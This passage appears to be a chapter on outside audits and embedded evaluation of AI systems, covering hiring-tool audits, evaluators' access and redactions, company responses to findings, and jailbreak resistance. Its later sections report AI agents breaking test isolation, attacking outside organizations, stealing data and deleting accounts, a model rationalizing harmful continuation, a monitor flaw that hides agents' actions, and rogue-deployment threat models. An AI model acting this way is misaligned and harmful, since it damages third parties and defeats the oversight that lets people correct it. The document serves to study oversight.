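In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) objected that pymetrics had funded the audit, limited its scope and helped write the paper reporting it. Four of that paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The company then advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues also doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the audit had gone badly.

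The auditors wrote the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, without pymetrics employees, and their contract let them publish unfavorable results. At the company's request, they removed one section, on how it trained its models, as the confidentiality terms required. The audit is good evidence that the code did what pymetrics said it did, but much weaker evidence that the product was fair, because the company had chosen the definition of fairness.

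The same thing could happen with the chatbot that told a patient to take methotrexate every day. If auditors agreed not to question the choice of medical test, they could truthfully report that the test worked as documented, even though it ignored dosing schedules. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* makes a similar point about audits that begin after an institution has chosen its system's goals.

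Companies that expect to fail an audit are also less likely to invite one. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, told The Markup that lawyers most often turned her down because an audit might reveal a problem the company couldn't fix, and the company could then no longer claim it hadn't known.

### HireVue describes its own audit

HireVue, which sold software that scored recorded job interviews, did hire O'Neil's firm, ORCAA. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of the product, for people early in their careers. The auditors read documents and asked employees, a customer and groups representing job seekers how the software might fail them. They did not test the models or the data.

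The report concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also warned that the audit was not comprehensive and that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. HireVue (2021) quoted the favorable conclusion in a press release and called the case "a representative use case".

HireVue told The Markup that it had been open about the scope, that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on one case, and that this case overlapped substantially with most applicants' experience. This could be true, but it contradicts the auditor's own description. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* said that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, and considered the pymetrics audit much more thorough. An auditor quoted in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) wouldn't call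 either one an audit, because there were no agreed standards.

The press release also announced that HireVue had stopped analyzing applicants' faces in new assessments. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported this change alongside the audit, but the change began before the audit. HireVue said its research had shown that analyzing faces no longer added much. The privacy group EPIC had challenged the company's claims in *In re HireVue*, a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, so outside pressure may have contributed to the change.

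The audit led to at least one change. HireVue's software sent about 5 percent of videos to a human because they contained too little to score. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that this happened more often to applicants from some ethnic groups, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap.

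This may not have helped those applicants. A human now reviewed their answers as rarely as everyone else's, and a human might have been more forgiving of a short answer than the software was. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word that it had made the changes, without checking.

### The two arrangements side by side

| | Gender Shades | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The answers any developer could get | Source code, manuals and client data |
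| Independence | The researchers chose the companies, the test and what to publish | The company paid and agreed the scope; the auditors chose the methods and kept editorial control |
| Speed of response | New versions 66 to 190 days after private notice | Up to 30 days for repairs before publication, but the program passed |
| Breadth of change | Large gains on the tested task; uncertain on others | The audit mostly confirmed an existing process |

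The two cases can't show which arrangement makes companies respond better. Buolamwini and Gebru found a serious flaw, so the companies had something to fix. The pymetrics auditors found nothing that broke the agreed rule, so nobody knows how the company would have responded to a serious flaw.

They do show that an auditor can have both independence and access. An auditor could read the source code and still choose which groups to compare. A company might refuse those terms, but a regulator could require them and pay the auditor from a central fund, as in Gujarat. New York City already requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

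### Public tests of newer models

Researchers still test products the way Gender Shades did. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measures gender and skin-tone bias in image generators from Google and OpenAI. These are harder to judge than the products Gender Shades tested, which labelled the gender of members of parliament in photographs. Those labels could be marked right or wrong, but a request for a picture of a doctor has no single right answer, so a company can reasonably dispute what mix of people its product should draw.

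Newer models also make it harder to tell whether a test led to a change. GPT-5 handled mental health problems better, for example, but the improvement had several possible causes. Anyone who wants to know what a public test achieved should save the exact questions, keep some of them unpublished, and run them all again on the next version and on products from companies the first test didn't name. The GAO could do this with the four chatbots it tested in secret in 2026.

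## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An AI company can show outside evaluators things that customers never see, and it can withdraw that access at any time. Evaluators who want to return have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, which may make them more useful to its engineers but less willing to criticize it publicly.

Suppose an evaluator visits the company whose chatbot told a patient to take methotrexate every day. She could read the medical release test in a morning and notice that it checks dose amounts but not dosing schedules, which an outsider might need months of questions to guess. But the company may consider the test a trade secret and ask her to leave the details out of her report. If she agrees, readers will learn that the test has a serious gap but not what it is. She can refuse, but then the company can invite someone else next time.

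She is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal models, records or staff. She and the company disagree about editorial control, the power to decide what a published evaluation includes or omits.

### Who tests and who pays

Developers do most of the testing they report. A 2026 mapping of 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models, classed 68 percent as internal. Outsiders mostly test by invitation. OpenAI has let other organizations test early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4, and arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for deception and hacking, among other things.

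METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations provide most of its funding. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. But the companies give METR a lot of free access to their models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In one investigation at OpenAI, it used about $400,000 worth of free access. If a company cut back this access, METR's other work would become harder too, although METR could presumably switch to a competitor's models.

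Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Companies probably wouldn't share such a model without rules like these, but the rules also prevent colleagues who might spot a mistake from seeing the evidence.

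Government testers also depend on being given access. When the White House asked in September 2026 for the US government to test new models first, the UK's AI Security Institute could not insist on seeing them.

### Four companies in one report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. They also explained how they used and monitored AI agents internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of them runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started a small one, but couldn't have made it highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring.

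In some earlier projects, companies had to approve METR's reports. This time, the companies could decide only whether METR used their nonpublic information. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

The companies still had a lot of influence. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. If five companies joined such a project and the one with the worst monitoring left, the report would cover only the four with better monitoring, and readers could not know that a fifth had taken part.

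METR disclosed that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any careful author might drop a weak claim, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss, because naming competitors side by side probably helped Gender Shades succeed.

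One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which was probably true in May. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had to admit that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. After that, the companies had more use for an outsider who could vouch for them.

### What outsiders can't see

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme, or covertly work against their developers, thinks serious testing has to happen inside the company. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Some of the worst failures may happen while the company is using the model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every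 use of the model. The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. If the model behaves better during tests, the results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in actual use.

An invited evaluator can at least decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page shows that Apollo did so for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants the access, but there is good evidence for the point about procedures. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One involved a single setting that could make the software mislabel an agent's actions, so the monitoring would probably miss them. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific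 knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). An Anthropic employee had started the collaboration, so the test was cooperative as well as adversarial.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organization GovAI, also give practical reasons for evaluators to work on site. A company could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely, but it changes those systems constantly, and outsiders couldn't easily check that the copy was accurate. Working on site can also be more secure, because the company doesn't have to send passwords for its most sensitive models over the internet.

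### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate what the agents had done and why.

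METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out of a visit to OpenAI that was meant to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back when they had questions about how it had put together the data, and again when they pointed out that the data were incomplete, this time giving them a fuller set. It might not have invited hostile investigators back. In total, the investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

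But OpenAI also chose the dates and the seven questions the investigators could examine. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's planned repairs were both out of scope. The investigators could therefore describe the failure in detail but couldn't judge whether OpenAI was fixing its cause. They also couldn't run the main model involved, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

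For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, three people had six days to study 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents were often unreliable, and in one case an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent had behaved deceptively. In a comment below the report on LessWrong, a discussion forum, a reader pointed out that the investigators had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing when the attack began.

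OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and said this had affected its judgment while drafting and editing. This worry is less selfish than the fear of losing a client, but it also pushes the evaluator to soften its report. Another LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could censor it and decide whether METR ever came back. That goes too far, since the report describes an embarrassing failure in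 great detail and METR stands by its conclusions. But the reader was right that OpenAI had set the limits of the investigation.

### Promises and negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its model training as well as the finished products. Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

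Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that an evaluator could take their secrets to a competitor. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

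Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks, and companies often ask for more in a negotiation than they expect to get. The disagreement is still plausible. A person who knew about earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that evaluators sometimes need the information the companies consider most secret in order to judge a risk.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The update said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given six METR employees workspace and equipment but could still require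 them to remove certain sensitive findings.

A right to redact is narrower than full editorial control, because the company can delete a number but can't rewrite the conclusion. The difference depends on who decides what is sensitive. If the company can call anything a trade secret, it can remove the evidence for a conclusion and leave readers little reason to believe it.

Even so, access can reveal what a company's public statements obscure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the real figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of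 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but many readers would have imagined a smaller number. Only someone who had seen the private report could have pointed this out, and METR did so even though it wanted to keep working with Anthropic. The public still had to take much of METR's assessment on trust because of the redactions.

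### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While the companies and evaluators were negotiating, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, saying that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) summarizes the dispute that followed.

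In an open letter on October 8, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. They said OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to working there. They also accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

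OpenAI said the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". The company said it had dismissed them after an investigation, and not for raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Their involvement made the timing look bad for OpenAI, but it doesn't show why the company dismissed them.

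Outsiders can't settle this from the two sides' statements, and both could be partly right. If the researchers did share secrets without permission, most companies would consider that a serious offense. Evaluators would suffer too if companies stopped trusting their staff to talk to outsiders. But even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues. Those who don't know exactly what the three did can't tell which conversations are still safe, and may avoid them all. In the hospital units that Amy Edmondson studied, staff seemed to report fewer errors where they expected punishment. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling its staff precisely what they may discuss with evaluators, without going into the three cases.

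### OpenAI's November pilots

On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They have quite different jobs:

- Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against OpenAI, and checking whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior.
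- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. It could make OpenAI's models safer, much as purple teaming does, but unlike an audit, it isn't mainly meant to give outsiders a reason to trust OpenAI's claims.

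Transluce published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and temporary workspace. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

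The new pilots give evaluators more right to explain what they couldn't see or say than METR had in its earlier projects.

| Assessment | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | The most capable internal models and private information about how each company used AI | Any nonpublic information; a company could also leave silently | A note where METR thought redactions were highly relevant |
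| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Six days; about 1,300 transcripts but not the main model | Any nonpublic information | The broad scope and terms, and whether important information was missing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months; selected models and records | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions |
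| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Nonpublic information and all results about internal-only models | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce's right to report a refusal does little harm to OpenAI if the company has good reasons for refusing. If Transluce writes that it asked for particular tests and OpenAI said no, journalists and regulators can ask why. In METR's earlier report, readers often couldn't tell that anything was missing. Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make it easier to compare its pilot with others.

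The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce can examine at least one such model, and outsiders can't test these models themselves. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught deception in a released model but missed it in an unreleased one. The public would hear only about the success. The board committee would know about the failure, which is much better than nobody knowing, but people outside OpenAI would have to trust the committee to act on it.

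### Talking to employees

The pilots also restrict whom the evaluators can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

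It makes sense to check what employees say, because someone at lunch may misremember a test or repeat a rumor, and publishing a mistake would be unfair to the company. But an engineer who wants to warn Apollo about a skipped test may not want her employer to hear about it first, especially after the October dismissals. In NASA's reporting system for pilots, by contrast, NASA usually removes the names before it shares a report.

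None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. Employees had reportedly discussed ChatGPT's flattery on Slack before the GPT-4o update in 2025, so an evaluator who read only the official test results could have missed that warning.

Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx thought that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

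### Do the pilots keep the promise?

The access OpenAI gave outside evaluators fell short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce said that its access was not comparable to employee-like access. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not met the commitment, but was still glad that credible evaluators were doing useful work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow.

It seems fair for a first attempt to be smaller than the final program. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. The METR pilot also gives the evaluator more freedom than one might expect from a pilot, since METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

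Apollo has been more critical. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

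Before Apollo Research agreed to the pilot, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Apollo accepted terms it considered too weak but kept the right to criticize them publicly. It has now used that right while still working inside OpenAI, which suggests that access hasn't silenced it. Apollo has yet to publish its two reports from the pilot, and Transluce's six-week pilot has barely begun, so it is too early to know whether the evaluators will find anything that OpenAI's own tests missed.

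### Trade secrets

Companies have reason to worry about their secrets. An evaluator who sits among the engineers may overhear a conversation unrelated to the assessment, or see how the company solves a problem that its competitors haven't solved, and the company can't make the evaluator forget it.

Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use. The company can lend evaluators its own computers, limit what they can open and check what they take away. It can also require a break before they work for a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they have supervised. With strict enough rules, evaluators might pose less risk than the company's own engineers, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

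Some of these precautions make the evaluation worse. An employee is less likely to admit a mistake to an evaluator if another employee is watching. Few people are qualified to do this work, so companies may have to wait longer for an evaluation if each evaluator can work at only one company at a time. A break before joining a competitor seems to do less harm, since it doesn't affect what the evaluator can see or ask.

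A company may also want to protect itself from bad publicity or a lawsuit, and can use trade secrets as an excuse for redactions. Charnock and colleagues therefore want the evaluator to keep editorial control and say whether redactions affect the conclusions. The company could remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

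Companies' legal worries are sometimes legitimate. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. An AI company that invites evaluators may likewise end up with a written record of its failures. As long as embedded evaluation is voluntary, that company takes a greater legal risk than a competitor that invites nobody and so has no such record.

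### Authority and the burden of proof

Better terms wouldn't give evaluators any power over the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

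The social ties are a fair concern, although the expertise that makes someone a good evaluator often comes from the same small community. METR also criticized Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which suggests that it can be critical. Gyges says that Anthropic's plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, but that seems unlikely because Anthropic let METR read the private version of its report. Gyges is right, however, that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

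A law could give evaluators some of that authority. Illinois's SB 315 already requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its requirements. Audits become harder to avoid, but developers still choose their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat once did.

Evaluation by invitation also leaves the burden of proof on the evaluator. If Apollo finds clear evidence that a model works against OpenAI, OpenAI will have to explain itself, but it can carry on as before if Apollo's access was too narrow to reach a conclusion. A drug company, by contrast, has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before anyone may prescribe it, so an inconclusive trial counts against the company.

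Putting the same burden on AI developers would be difficult because the UK institute has acknowledged that testing can't yet certify that an advanced model is safe. A regulator that demanded proof might have to either block every new model or accept weak evidence as proof.

Under a less demanding approach proposed by Apollo, a developer makes specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. One claim Apollo is testing at OpenAI is that models have not tried to work against the company during internal use. This approach at least makes OpenAI state what it believes and lets readers see which claims the evidence supports. Companies could also agree to stop making a claim in public whenever they refuse the access needed to check it.

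## What developers do with the findings

Even when an evaluator has good access and publishes a fair report, the developer may do nothing about the findings. Outsiders seldom see what happens inside the company, but they can check what it says it has done.

### Counting public responses

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, written by government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations. The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and classed 211 as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. That last condition makes it harder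 for a company to call the researchers' standards unreasonable.

Casper and colleagues then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the finding. The company also had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly credited the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86 percent.

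Suppose a tester publishes the chatbot's advice to take methotrexate every day. If the company retrains the model on the schedules of all weekly drugs but tells nobody, that doesn't count as a response under these rules. A line in the release notes about "better medical answers" wouldn't count either, because it names no specific change and credits no one. But if the company announces that it has blocked the tester's question, that is specific and credited, so only the test of proportion might exclude it. A company can therefore do better in this count by publicly blocking one question than by fixing the underlying problem without announcing it.

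Casper and colleagues documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, and only one case involved binding action. They also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concluded that formal rules on access, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. That is plausible, though Australia had formal rules for nursing homes and its inspectors still rarely punished anyone.

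### What the missing responses mean

A company that doesn't respond publicly to a finding may still have acted on it. It may keep quiet about a repair because describing it could help attackers, or because crediting an outsider means admitting that the company missed something. It may also have found the problem itself before the report came out, or already replaced the model.

Companies may have acted on anywhere from 14 percent of the significant findings, if they did nothing about the other 154, to 100 percent, if they dealt with them all. If they dealt with half of the 154 without announcing it, the share would be 57 percent. Companies do sometimes make unannounced repairs, as Face++ did after Gender Shades.

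Companies may also have announced fixes that didn't work. The count is a good measure of how often outsiders can connect a finding to a repair, which they need to do before they can trust the repair.

The study's headline figures combine invited and uninvited testers, so they can't show whether companies respond better to one or the other. Separate figures could mislead too, because credit doesn't always reflect a tester's influence. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly credited the British and American institutes they worked with because joint publicity was part of the arrangement, while an uninvited academic might prompt just as many repairs and get no credit. Invited testers may also report a flaw privately and see it fixed without publishing it, and a study of published reports would miss those fixes.

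The public record was already thin two years earlier. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on red teaming and found muted responses to the papers. They also examined six exercises, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and the one at DEF CON. Specific examples of the harmful behavior testers had found were public for only three of the six. There was no standard for what to report, and Feffer and colleagues warned that treating red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". Their sample is small, and it is not representative because they picked the exercises from news stories and published reports. Like Casper and colleagues, they could judge only what companies had disclosed.

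*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document its repairs and its reasons for them, and send this record to the outside verifier and the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check whether the repair had made anything related worse. People outside the company would then know whether the repair worked, and the company's trade secrets could stay confidential.

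### Narrow and general fixes

The narrowest way to fix a chatbot is to block certain words or questions, as OpenAI did after Nasr and colleagues published their attack on ChatGPT. A developer can also train the model on the reported prompts, pairing each with a safe answer. This may help with similar prompts, but the model may learn little more than how to answer the reported ones.

More general fixes address the flaw's cause or its consequences. A developer might add a wide range of drug schedules to the model's training, have a second system check answers before users see them, or change the rules for releasing a model, as OpenAI did after the overly agreeable GPT-4o update.

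Layers of defense work best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 attacks, and a separate monitor, tested alone, catches 90 of the same 100. If the two fail independently, about one attack gets past both. If the attacks that get past the model also tend to get past the monitor, as many as ten could succeed. The developer has to test the two together to learn how many do.

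Even a general fix is rarely complete. A language model's answers depend on billions of numbers set during training, and engineers usually can't identify the ones responsible for a mistake about methotrexate. More training makes a bad answer less likely, but people can ask about a drug in more ways than anyone can check. Some dangerous information is also useful, since a chatbot needs information about overdoses to tell users that they have taken one.

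If a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can run a copy, and the company can't fix those copies. Users can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and turn off any monitoring around it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

### A test with three sets of prompts

Testers usually tell a narrow fix from a general one by trying prompts that the developers have never seen. Suppose testers give the medical chatbot's developers 100 prompts, and 40 of them produce dangerous advice. The testers keep two more sets of 100 to themselves, one with variants of the reported prompts that use different wording and different patients, and one with new kinds of attack. Each also produces 40 failures at first. After the developers make their repair, the testers run all three sets again.

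| Prompts | Failures before | Failures after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the developers | 40 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 95% |
| Fresh variants | 40 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 25% |
| New kinds of attack | 40 in 100 | 38 in 100 | 5% |

The company could truthfully announce that it had removed 95 percent of the failures its testers reported. The chatbot would be about 20 times safer only for people who type one of the reported prompts, but most readers would think it was that much safer in general.

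How much the repair helps patients depends on how people reach the flaw. If 10 percent of dangerous conversations resemble the reported prompts, 60 percent resemble the variants and 30 percent are of new kinds, the failure rate after the repair is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 38, or about 30 in 100. This is about a quarter lower than before the repair.

Sets of 100 are also rather small. The model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so the fall from 40 to 38 could easily be luck, and some of the fall from 40 to 30 might be too. Once the developers have seen which hidden variants still fail and trained on them, those variants belong with the reported prompts, and the testers have to write new ones.

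In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed leading developers' safety disclosures and found that companies rarely evaluated their models both with and without safeguards. They argue that either result alone can mislead. If a company reports only that its finished chatbot fails 2 times in 100, readers can't tell whether it would fail 40 times in 100 without safeguards or still only about 2. The difference matters if someone later finds a way around the safeguards.

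### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute tracks how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, because the expert had to develop a new attack.

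According to the institute, this kind of progress followed after several companies added layers of protection, including new safety training and live monitoring, and put more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. Greater intelligence alone doesn't seem to account for the progress. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

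The comparison is between two systems, not one system before and after a repair, so the second may have had better safeguards from the start. It also covers one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. As in the table, the improvement was large where developers had worked and small elsewhere. This gap may partly reflect a sensible choice, since a biological weapon could kill far more people than most other misuse.

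It is also hard to judge how safe a system is from the hours needed to jailbreak it. An amateur would probably need much longer than an expert, so seven hours is more reassuring than it sounds. But once somebody has found a jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds. The institute had found one in every system it tested, so these safeguards delayed attacks and made them harder but did not prevent them.

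### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published a lot about its own failures in 2026, so its response is easier to follow. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It announced on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations.

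In each case an outside partner had built the test. The model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but it could reach the real internet because the partner's setup was faulty. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted at least one account. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

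OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, much as a press release about one workplace led others nearby to comply. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth case, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Outsiders who had not yet criticized Anthropic thus contributed to both discoveries.

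### A less comfortable explanation

In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. On that account, the main fix was to the test environment.

In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also replayed the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might harm someone but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue.

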